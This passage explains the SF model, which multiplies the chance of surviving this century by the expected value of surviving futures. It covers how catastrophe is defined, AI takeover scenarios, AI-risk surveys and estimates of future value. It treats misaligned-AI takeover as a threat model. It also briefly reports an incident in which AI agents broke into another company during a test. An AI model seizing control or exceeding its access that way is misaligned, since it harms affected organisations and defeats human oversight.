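# Splitting AI's stakes into the chance of survival and the value of surviving futures

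## The formula and where it comes from

People who want the long-run future to go well can try to prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning an event such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI that destroys all or nearly all of the future's value. They can also try to improve the future that follows if no such catastrophe happens. A short formula puts both on one scale by multiplying the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the value of the future if it is avoided, then adding whatever value remains after a catastrophe. Philosophers arrived at it over roughly two decades of writing about existential risk and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate many of our most important decisions. Advanced AI has made the formula more useful because it could change both the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the value of the future that follows.

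### Expected value

The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of paying £50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £5, even though it never pays £5.

Ranking actions by expected value also requires assuming that an uncertain prospect is worth exactly its expected value. Beckstead (2013) calls this assumption Risk Neutrality in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He needs it because any single project will probably do very little to the long-term prospects of civilisation, so the case for it has to rest on a small chance of an enormous gain. For example, he gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. The expected duration is then at least 10 billion years, and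 reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Nearly all of those years come from a scenario with a probability of one in ten thousand. A risk-neutral person would take that bet, though many people would not.

The expected value might also not exist. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence about humanity's future plausibly supports something like a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no average. Someone who is impartial, adds up value and cares only about expected value would then have no grounds for ranking any real-world option above any other. The formula works only if Wilkinson is wrong or some repair to the theory restores finite values.

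### From two cases to a product

The formula needs a scale for value. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Philip Trammell set out the model for the research group Forethought. They measure value by how much better or worse the universe is because of intelligent life that began on Earth. The total extinction of Earth-originating life has a value of 0, and the best feasible future has a value of 1. They place the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of one's own probability distribution over value, so about one in ten thousand futures drawn at random from that distribution would be better.

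Now sort every possible future into two groups, according to whether an existential catastrophe happens this century. Each future belongs to exactly one group. By the law of total probability, in its version for averages, one can take the average value within each group, weight it by the probability of that group, and add:

expected value of the future = S × (value given survival) + (1 − S) × (value given catastrophe)

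S is the probability of survival, meaning the chance that no existential catastrophe happens this century. Value given survival is the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe happens, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Trammell call this Flourishing and write it F. Value given catastrophe is the expected value if one does happen. The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever the world is like, even if the things that threaten survival also make surviving futures worse.

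To turn the sum into a simple product, the catastrophe term has to drop out, and this is where assumptions come in. Forethought's derivation starts with a strict definition: civilisation survives this century if nothing has happened by 2100 to lock it into a future worth 0. The catastrophe term is then exactly zero. But hardly anything besides extinction would count as a catastrophe. On many moral views, a future run by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) is very unlikely to be worth literally nothing, so preventing an AI takeover would count as improving F, which is not how anyone uses the words. MacAskill and Trammell therefore widen the definition to include events that all but guarantee a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Other writers draw the line elsewhere. With the wider definition the catastrophe term is close to zero, and

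expected value of the future ≈ S × F

They call this the SF model.

F involves one more step, because reaching 2100 is not the same as lasting a billion years. Forethought's derivation therefore also includes the chance of surviving the later centuries, given survival in this one. If nearly all value lies in the distant future, a civilisation that survives this century but dies in a later one adds almost nothing. The derivation thus has three factors: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving afterwards, and the value of the future if both happen. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change the chance of surviving afterwards, and that it is the same for all the actions being compared. They divide it out, since multiplying every option by the same constant doesn't change their order. Their S × F is therefore proportional to expected value rather than equal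 to it. If the chance of surviving the later centuries were one half, every total would be half as large, but the ratios between options would stay the same.

That assumption matters because a treaty or institution that made civilisation permanently more stable would raise the factor that was removed, and the model would show no gain from it.

### A worked example

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, supposes that the chance of survival is about 80% and that a surviving future is on average about 10% as good as the best feasible one. He says that these are close to his own views. With S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, and nothing left after a catastrophe,

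0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08

or 8% of the value of the best feasible future. As with the lottery ticket, 8% is an average and need not describe any outcome that could occur. It combines an 80% chance of futures that average 0.1 with a 20% chance of roughly nothing.

The formula can be drawn as a square with sides of length 1, whose area stands for the certainty of a best feasible future. S runs along the bottom edge and F up the left-hand edge, forming a rectangle 0.8 wide and 0.1 high, with an area of 0.08. Making survival certain would add a strip to the right of the rectangle, 0.2 wide and 0.1 high, with an area of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would instead add a block above the rectangle, 0.8 wide and 0.9 high, with an area of 0.72, which is 36 times as large as the strip. The remaining corner, with an area of 0.18, fills up only when both sides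 grow, and it is easy to count twice by mistake.

The rectangle also shows the value of small changes. Raising S by one percentage point adds a strip as high as F, which is worth 0.001. Raising F by one point adds a strip as wide as S, which is worth 0.008. MacAskill points out that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk of catastrophe, since 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1. The rectangle doesn't show how hard it is to raise S or F.

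All of this assumes, as MacAskill and Trammell state, that F is positive. If surviving futures were worse than extinction on average, the rectangle would extend below the base of the square, and raising S would lower the expected value.

The missing catastrophe term is negligible under Forethought's cutoff. Futures after a catastrophe are then worth at most about 0.001, so the term adds at most 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 to the total of 0.08. The term can matter more under a looser definition of catastrophe, such as one that includes some AI takeovers with moderately good results. If futures after a catastrophe are worth 0.05 on average under that definition, the total becomes 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09. Preventing catastrophe altogether still brings the total to 0.1, so the gain from doing so falls from 0.02 to 0.01. In general, raising S increases the total by the change in S times the difference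 between F and the average value of futures after a catastrophe. Setting that average to zero in this example lowers the total by only a ninth but doubles the apparent benefit of preventing catastrophe. If a catastrophe led to a future full of suffering, the benefit would instead be larger than the simple product suggests.

### Why AI raises the question

An asteroid impact could end civilisation. Deflecting the asteroid raises the chance of survival but leaves the value of the future as it would have been without the threat. The two factors are harder to separate for AI.

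AI could either raise or lower humanity's chance of survival. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish existential risk as a subject, wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that superintelligence has dangers that humanity will have to face at some point. He still thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could reduce other risks, for example by advising on policy.

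AI could also change what a surviving future is like. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a key moment of lock-in, when some arrangement of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent. The risk of lock-in is greatest if control passes from humans to AI, whether or not humans give it up willingly. A world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space could also become fixed once AGI exists. Civilisation could survive a bad decision on any of these and still lose a large share of what it might have achieved. MacAskill suggests raising F by making it harder for a small group of people to seize power, and by giving advanced AI good and reflective values as well as making it corrigible, that is, willing to accept correction.

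The benefits and dangers of AI partly overlap, though people usually list them separately. The benefits include cures for disease, great wealth and perhaps a civilisation spread across the galaxy. The dangers include extinction, which people consider so bad in large part because it would prevent those benefits. Adding the two lists together therefore counts those benefits twice, once as something to gain and once as something to lose. Writing the stakes as S × F, the chance of survival multiplied by the value of surviving futures, makes the overlap visible because the value of those futures appears only once.

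### From one factor to two

For its first decade, the literature concentrated on S. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he named Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He acknowledged that there are other moral aims. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, he wrote that for a risk-neutral utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". In 2013 he restated Maxipok as a guide for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, arguing that a catastrophe would destroy an enormous amount of expected value.

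Maxipok ranks actions by S alone, which gives the same ranking as S × F if no action changes F. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states that the probability of survival is a good stand-in for expected value only if value given survival varies little from one intervention to another. Bostrom thought this condition might roughly hold because the likely futures may be either very good or very bad, with little in between. Later writers have disputed this.

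Beckstead had already questioned that condition in his 2013 dissertation. He agreed that an x% risk of existential catastrophe reduces the expected value of the future by x%, but other things can also change the value of the whole future by some fraction. For example, one generation could do this by teaching the next slightly better moral values, if the improvement persisted. He described the world's development as a trajectory, like a set of graphs of wealth, happiness, knowledge and so on over time, and distinguished events that only move the world along its trajectory faster from events that change the trajectory itself. Edison's invention of the light bulb is the first kind, because someone else would have invented it later. Beckstead's example of the second kind is the US Constitution, which could easily have been different and is now hard to alter.

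He concluded that people should look for good trajectory changes in general, of which preventing extinction is an extreme case. He granted that preventing a catastrophe would do more good than a small improvement in social norms, but the small improvement might be much easier to bring about, and Bostrom's argument had not ruled that out. Usage has since narrowed. *Past and future trajectory changes* reserves the term for improvements that work through some mechanism other than preventing existential catastrophe. The effects must be extremely long-lasting and morally significant, and not something that would have come about a little later anyway. In this sense, a trajectory change is a change in F.

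In *Existential risk and existential hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed a definition of existential risk in terms of expected value. This led them to define a counterpart, existential hope, as the chance that something extremely good happens. In 2025, MacAskill and Trammell presented a model that multiplies the chance of survival by the value of surviving futures, and they gave rough numbers for each factor. They first observe that the action that most increases one factor is very unlikely to be the one that most increases the product.

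*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the same split with different letters, P for the probability of no catastrophe and K for the value of the future without one. It calls the effect an action has through P its existential impact, and the effect it has through K its trajectory impact. In one of the paper's examples, the two impacts go in opposite directions. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. The same government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. The expected value is 0.99 × K without the world government and 1 × 0.95K with it. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice, even though it lowers expected value by about 4%. MacAskill and Assadi (2026)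 make a shorter case against Maxipok in *Against Maxipok*.

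## What counts as survival, and how likely it is

The size of S depends on which events one calls existential catastrophes. Two people who expect the same events might put S above 99% if they count only the end of all intelligent life from Earth, or below 10% if they count every permanent loss of more than half of the future's potential. Either definition works if all three numbers in the formula are based on it. The mistake is to take S from a forecast that uses one definition and the other two numbers from an argument that uses another.

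### Where authors draw the line

The narrowest definition of survival is avoiding extinction, but "extinction" has two meanings in this literature. Human extinction means that no humans or descendants of humans are left. The extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life means that no other intelligent species or AI from Earth is left either. An AI that killed every human and then built its own civilisation would cause human extinction but not the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life.

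Even without AI, human extinction might not end intelligent life from Earth. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, considers a pandemic that kills every human but leaves other species intact. Earth would stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and he thinks it more likely than not that nonhuman life would develop a civilisation in that time. If he is right, less than half of the chance of such a pandemic should be subtracted from S. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen was more pessimistic in a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. He finds it plausible that evolution rarely produces a technological culture that builds on itself from one generation to the next. An engineered pandemic might then be the main way for intelligent life from Earth to die out, because nothing similar would replace us.

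MacAskill and Trammell's cutoff of 0.1 percentage points is just above the value of extinction. They call avoiding a future that close to zero "survival*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from literal survival. Whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends on how much value it leaves, not on what kind of event it is. An AI that seized control and filled the galaxy with worthless structures would have caused a catastrophe, but one that seized control, kept people comfortable and produced a future worth 0.02 would not have, because 0.02 is twenty times the cutoff. MacAskill admits in a footnote that some AI takeovers and human coups therefore count as failures to survive while others count as reductions in F, and that this can be unintuitive. He and Trammell couldn't think of a better division, but theirs at least counts the classic takeover scenarios, which destroy essentially all value,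 as catastrophes.

People living through an AI takeover might be unable to tell whether it counted as survival. That could depend on whether the AI was conscious, or on what it did with distant galaxies a million years later.

MacAskill rejects human control as the test of survival, although it would be closer to how most people talk about AI risk. One reason is that the boundary of human control is blurry. He also thinks a future outside human control could have substantial value, in which case the catastrophe term would no longer be negligible. And he wants some people to work on improving such futures, which is hard to justify with a model that sets their value to zero.

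The cutoff gives odd results for very bad futures. A future full of suffering might be worth −0.3, which is far from zero, so it counts as survival and lowers F. MacAskill accepts this for s-risks, meaning risks of astronomical suffering, though few people would say that such a civilisation had avoided an existential catastrophe. Aliens cause a related problem, because the model counts only the difference that life from Earth makes. If aliens would otherwise have settled our region of space and used it well, an AI that covered the region in worthless structures would make a large negative difference, so this too would strictly count as survival. MacAskill thinks this violates the spirit of the argument, so for that comparison he sets zero at the value of a takeover by non-sentient AI that spreads through space pursuing a valueless goal.

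Linch Zhang set a far higher cutoff in 2021, when he asked how much money effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, should pay to reduce existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. He called a catastrophe existential if it would permanently leave Earth-originating intelligent life with under 50% of the value it could otherwise have achieved. This includes both extinction, at 0%, and the worst possible future of suffering, at −100%, so Zhang's definition handles s-risks more naturally than the SF cutoff does. But it also counts some very good futures as existential catastrophes. A permanent dictatorship that achieved 45% of the possible value would qualify, although it would be more than four times as good as the average surviving future, which MacAskill estimates at 10%.

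### One set of expectations under three definitions

Suppose that this century could turn out in three ways. Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct with probability 0.05, leaving a future worth 0. AI takes over without causing extinction with probability 0.15, and the future is then worth 0.02. With probability 0.80 humans go on directing events, and the future is worth 0.10 on average. The numbers are only for illustration. They give an expected value of

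0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.083

If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, S is 0.95 and the value given catastrophe is 0. F then averages the value of human-directed and AI-directed futures, which is about 0.087 (0.083 ÷ 0.95).

If takeover counts as a catastrophe too, S is 0.80 and F is 0.10. The chance of catastrophe is 0.20, and three quarters of that is takeover, so the average value given catastrophe is 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015.

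For a line at 50%, we also need to know how much the human-directed futures vary in value. Suppose one in ten of them is worth 0.55 and the rest are worth 0.05, which still averages 0.10. Suppose also that every future worth less than half of the best feasible one fell short because of a permanent loss that Zhang would call existential. S is then 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08, and F is 0.55. The other futures have a combined probability of 0.92 and are worth about 0.042 on average.

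| What counts as catastrophe | S | F | Value given catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 0.95 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Extinction or AI takeover | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Any future below half of the best feasible value | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.042 | 0.083 |

The SF cutoff, applied strictly, puts this example in the first row, because a takeover worth 0.02 is well above the cutoff. A takeover worth 0.0005 would belong in the second row.

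The probabilities and values of the outcomes are the same in every row, though S falls from 0.95 to 0.08. Ignoring the catastrophe term omits none of the expected value in the first row, about 4% in the second and 47% in the third. The share is so large in the third row because futures after a "catastrophe" are so likely there and some are not much worse than an ordinary future. Mixing the rows is also a mistake. For example, taking S from the first row and F from the second gives 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, which is about 14% too high because it values AI-directed futures as highly as human-directed ones.

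Suppose a project moves one percentage point of probability from takeover to the human-directed future. The gain is 0.01 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.0008. If takeover counts as a catastrophe, the project raises S from 0.80 to 0.81. If only extinction counts, S stays at 0.95 and F rises from about 0.0874 to 0.0882. Multiplying that increase by 0.95 gives 0.0008 again. But someone who counted takeover as a catastrophe and also set the value after it to zero would get 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, overstating the benefit by a quarter.

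The general rule for raising S uses the average value given catastrophe, so here it gives a gain of 0.01 × (0.10 − 0.015) = 0.00085, which is slightly too high. The rule is exact when a project reduces extinction and takeover in their existing proportions, one part extinction to three parts takeover. This project prevents only takeovers, which leave more value than extinction does. Reducing the risk of extinction by a percentage point would gain the full 0.001. If takeovers left a future worth −0.05, which is worse than extinction, reducing their risk by a percentage point would gain 0.0015.

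Someone could also try to improve the outcome of a takeover without changing its probability. Raising the value after takeover from 0.02 to 0.03 would gain 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015, nearly twice as much as reducing the chance of takeover by one percentage point. If takeover counts as a catastrophe, though, neither S nor F changes, so multiplying them would show no gain. MacAskill rejected drawing the line for survival at human control because he didn't want to leave out this kind of work.

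### The dispute over where AI safety belongs

Many people debated these definitions publicly in March 2025, when Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited users of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, to spend a week on "existential choices". He asked them to judge whether extra effort would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive", and to place their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement that reducing the chance of extinction should come first. In a footnote to *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, explaining that most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish. Another footnote limited the second option to improvements that don't work by reducing extinction risk.

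Under this definition, most work to prevent AI takeover does not count as work to prevent extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, but he voted against the statement because he expected AI to outlive us in many cases even if it killed every human. He thought the danger of literal extinction came mostly from future wars. Another user thought Cotton-Barratt had read the scale backwards. William Kiely complained that the footnote completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning, so he ignored the footnote and voted fairly strongly in favour. Two people who agreed about the danger from AI could therefore vote opposite ways, and adding up the votes would mix answers to different questions.

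In reply to Kiely, Tremlett considered changing the footnote to count a world of morally valuable digital minds as survival, and one run by AI without consciousness or moral value as extinction, which would fit Kiely's intuition better. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then need to agree about moral value before they could agree about what extinction was. He also asked how to classify an otherwise worthless AI system if some small part of it had a little moral value. The SF model has the same difficulty because it also defines survival by value, but under its cutoff, a small part counts if it is worth more than 0.1% of the best feasible future.

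Cotton-Barratt preferred to divide the work by who controls the future. MacAskill had distinguished four aims: ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has a future, making human-controlled futures more likely, making human-controlled futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better. Cotton-Barratt suggested putting the first two on one side of the debate and the last two on the other. This would group preventing AI takeover with preventing extinction, as most people expect.

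Alignment work, which tries to give AI the goals people intend, was the hardest to classify. Maxime Riché counted it among the most powerful ways to increase the value of surviving futures, and thought both sides of the debate were about existential risk. Tremlett doubted anyone could choose a superintelligence's values, and said he would try to control one mostly because of the risk of extinction. A user named jackva questioned the whole exercise, arguing that few interventions predictably affect only one side.

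That objection is right about much of AI safety. In the example above, an alignment project that prevents one percentage point of takeover is worth 0.0008 whether we record the gain under S or F. But the label matters when someone uses it to set priorities. A funder who supported only "survival" and defined it as Tremlett did would turn down a project that a funder using Cotton-Barratt's division would accept.

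The participants' probabilities also differ partly because they defined extinction differently. In the symposium, Fin Moorhouse put the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct this century at much less than 1%, as he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill gave a rough 1–5% chance of reaching a point of no return this century, after which humans and most other mammals die, technologically capable intelligence never evolves again, and the remaining life dies out within about a billion years. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance that a misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere at about 90% without an enforced global moratorium. He counted this as extinction even if AI successors survived, because he didn't think they would be alive or matter morally. Moorhouse could have accepted every event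 in Colbourn's forecast and still answered less than 1%, provided the AI survived. They also disagree about what is likely to happen, but the difference between their figures doesn't measure that disagreement.

### What the forecasts ask

The largest of the recent surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It asked them for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human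 species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 round, from 1,321 answers. The median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. If many people answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move the median that far.

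AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to three versions of the question, one of which asked only about the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives medians of 5% or 10% for all three in 2023, so the wording made little difference to the typical answer. In the 2024 round, the 1,489 answers to the three versions had a mean of 18.2%, and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Wording mattered far more in the survey's questions about automation. Portfolio reports that researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. The 56-year gap between the answers to such similar questions is a reason to distrust any precise reading of the answers about catastrophe.

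AI Impacts thinks the sample also probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, since those companies now publish less in the venues from which it drew its list. The answers were over 18 months old when they were published, and they predate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. But people with very different estimates of S can favour a slowdown.

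Summaries of such surveys often omit half of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% as AI researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk" within a hundred years, from the 2023 survey, although that version of the question also covered disempowerment. It also lists well-known people's estimates of "doom", from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, so some of the range must come from differing definitions.

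A few people give figures for extinction itself. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, interviewed current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about one half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. These figures are the beliefs of some well-informed people and don't show what a typical AI researcher would answer.

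Self-selection is even stronger in Kestin and Soares's survey of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event. The survey used a version of AI Impacts' question with ranges instead of exact numbers. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Among the fifteen people who had previously heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The survey helps show how a talk and a discussion can change the minds of people who chose to come, but it provides almost no evidence about S.

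Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention, so their answers depend on that assumption. Someone who accepted a 70% risk under that assumption and a 20% risk otherwise, and who thought the assumption had a 50% chance of holding, would put the overall risk at 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 45%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters and later checks their accuracy, asked in late spring 2026 about a more concrete event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Deaths are easier to verify than disempowerment. But civilisation could recover fully from a catastrophe of that size, and an AI could take permanent control while killing hardly anyone.

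### From a forecast to S

Someone who defines catastrophe as extinction or severe disempowerment can subtract AI Impacts' median answer of 10% from 1 to get S = 0.90, leaving aside risks other than AI. They must then estimate the average value of futures after such a catastrophe. They can't assume it is zero, because disempowered humans might live well under AI rule and the AI's own civilisation might have value.

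To count only extinction, one needs the share of that 10% in which all intelligent life from Earth dies out, AI included. For Moorhouse this share would be tiny. For the SF model one needs a different share, the part that ends within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. Call this share z. Then, for AI alone,

S = 1 − 0.10 × z

S is 0.91 if nine tenths of these outcomes are nearly worthless, 0.95 if half are, and 0.99 if a tenth are. The outcomes that are not nearly worthless are averaged into F. Suppose half of the 10% is nearly worthless, the other half is worth 0.02 on average, and every other future averages 0.10. Then F is (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.02) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.096.

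The choice between the median and the mean also matters. The median is the middle researcher's answer. If each respondent is equally likely to be right, however, the probability to use is the mean, 18.3%, which gives full weight to a few very high answers. If nine tenths of the outcomes are nearly worthless, S then falls to about 0.84. The same survey can therefore support values of S from 0.84 to 0.99, even if no one disputes the answers.

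Other forecasts need other additions:

| Forecast | What one must add to get S for the SF model |
|---|---|
| Human extinction or severe disempowerment from AI (Portfolio) | The share of these outcomes that is nearly worthless, and the share that happens by 2100 |
| The same, if AI companies proceed unimpeded (Kestin and Soares) | All of the above, plus the chance that they do proceed unimpeded and the risk if they don't |
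| Human extinction from AI within a decade (L.A. Times) | The chance that whatever outlives humans is nearly worthless, the risk of worthless takeovers that spare humans, and the risk in later decades |
| An AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people (insider.gr) | The chance that it leads to a nearly worthless future, and the risk of worthless takeovers with fewer deaths |
| Extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life (Tremlett) | The risk of nearly worthless futures in which intelligent life continues |

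All but the last of these forecasts are about AI alone, so an estimate of the chance of survival also has to include engineered pandemics, wars and human coups that leave almost no value. Adding a separate forecast for each could count the same event more than once. For example, a war in which one side uses AI to release a pathogen could appear in the forecasts for AI, war and pandemics.

MacAskill considers values of S from 0.65 to 0.99 reasonable and uses 0.80 as his main illustration. To get 0.80 from the mean answer to AI Impacts' question, one would have to assume that every case of extinction or severe disempowerment is nearly worthless and happens this century. That gives an S of about 0.82, and one would then have to add roughly two percentage points of risk from everything else. Someone who expected most AI takeovers to produce a future worth even 1% of the best feasible one would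 need a much higher S and would have to count those takeovers in F.

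## How good a surviving future can be expected to be

Surveys of experts give a starting point for estimating S, the chance of survival. Estimates of F, the value given survival, depend much more on moral philosophy and on guesses about what a very advanced civilisation would do with its resources. MacAskill considers anything from 0.01 to 0.5 reasonable, a fiftyfold range.

### What the number means

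Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and the values between them are defined by gambles. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill define a future as worth p if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. If F is 0.1, the uncertain prospect of surviving is as good as a one in ten chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. That doesn't mean anyone should take the gamble, because it could be wrong to risk other people's lives for a better outcome. The definition also applies only to moral views that can compare any two prospects, which some can't.

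*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that a future worth only 0.00001 of the best feasible one might be wonderful by today's standards, though the number can make it sound barren. Our own world with all the pain removed might be worth about that little.

The value 1 is not an upper bound either, since it marks only the 99.99th percentile. MacAskill still treats 1 as the maximum for F, which is safe unless the very best futures are extraordinarily good. If the top one in ten thousand were worth more than 10,000 on average, they alone would raise F above 1.

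Fixing the scale at a percentile also means that F can fall when the average future improves. Suppose that most surviving futures are worth between 0 and 1 units, with an average of 0.5, and that a rare kind is worth 1,000 units. If the rare kind has a probability of one in 20,000, it lies above the 99.99th percentile, so the best feasible future is worth about 1 unit and F is about 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. If the probability rises to one in 5,000, the rare kind becomes the best feasible future. The average value rises from 0.55 units to 0.7, but F falls to 0.0007 because the best feasible future is now worth a thousand times as much. Two people's estimates of F are therefore comparable only if they roughly agree on what the best feasible future is.

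### Aliens

Because F counts only the difference that life from Earth makes, it depends on whether somebody else would have used the same resources. MacAskill thinks there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. Let f be the expected value of the future ignoring aliens, and f* the value of a best feasible future, also ignoring them. Let A be the fraction of our resources that aliens would use, on average, in our absence. MacAskill assumes that the two civilisations would split contested resources evenly and put them to equally good uses on average, and that value is proportional to resources. Life from Earth then takes half of A away from the aliens, who would have produced fA/2 with it. He subtracts that amount from both the average future and the best one:

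F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

With f = 0.1, f* = 1 and A = 0.5, the amount is 0.025. Subtracting it lowers the value of the average future by a quarter, from 0.1 to 0.075, and the value of the best feasible future by a fortieth, from 1 to 0.975. F is therefore 0.075 ÷ 0.975, or about 0.077.

The formula appears to leave out the half of the contested resources that life from Earth loses to the aliens. This is easiest to see when A = 1. If aliens would use everything we would have used, and use it just as well, our existence should make no difference on average, but the formula still gives it a value of f/2. Subtracting the lost resources as well makes the average future worth 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.025 = 0.05 and the best one 0.75 − 0.025 = 0.725, so F is about 0.069. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about f itself.

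### Why most good futures might fall far short

The case for a low F starts from what Forethought calls common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them very happy and free. They have given up war, restored the natural world and almost ended the suffering of animals and digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a single flaw, perhaps one that its inhabitants never notice, could still make this future miss nearly all of the achievable value, though most people would probably say it achieves most of it.

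Small size is one such flaw. If a galaxy of flourishing lives is billions of times better than one solar system of them, a civilisation that stays at home loses almost all the value it could have had, even though everyone in it flourishes. The treatment of digital minds is a harder problem, because there may be no safe choice. If people own digital minds the way they own software, an enormous population might live much worse than it could. If digital minds can vote, they could soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well, so a civilisation that filled space with blissful machines would have achieved nearly everything on one theory of wellbeing and almost nothing on another.

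These disputes are easy to miss today because people mostly agree on goods such as health and wealth, which help with almost any aim. History isn't reassuring either, because most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other severe wrongs, and many of them, including some of the victims, didn't see these as wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a toy model in which the value of the future is a product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One bad score is enough to ruin the product. Their example has the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to only 0.021. With five factors the expected value is 1/32, or about 0.03. They compare this with a best feasible future of about 0.48, which is the 99.9th percentile. At the 99.99th percentile, which they use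 elsewhere, the best feasible future is about 0.64. Dividing the average by the value at that percentile gives F for different numbers of factors:

| Number of independent factors | Average value | Value at the 99.99th percentile | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.009 |

Using five factors gives a figure close to MacAskill's own, but the argument gives no reason to use five. The model also assumes that the factors are independent, but a civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well might also govern space well. If all five factors always had the same score, F would be about 0.17, more than three times as high as with independent factors. The model explains well how F could be low when most things go well, but it gives almost no help in choosing a value for F.

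### Whether moral views agree that the target is narrow

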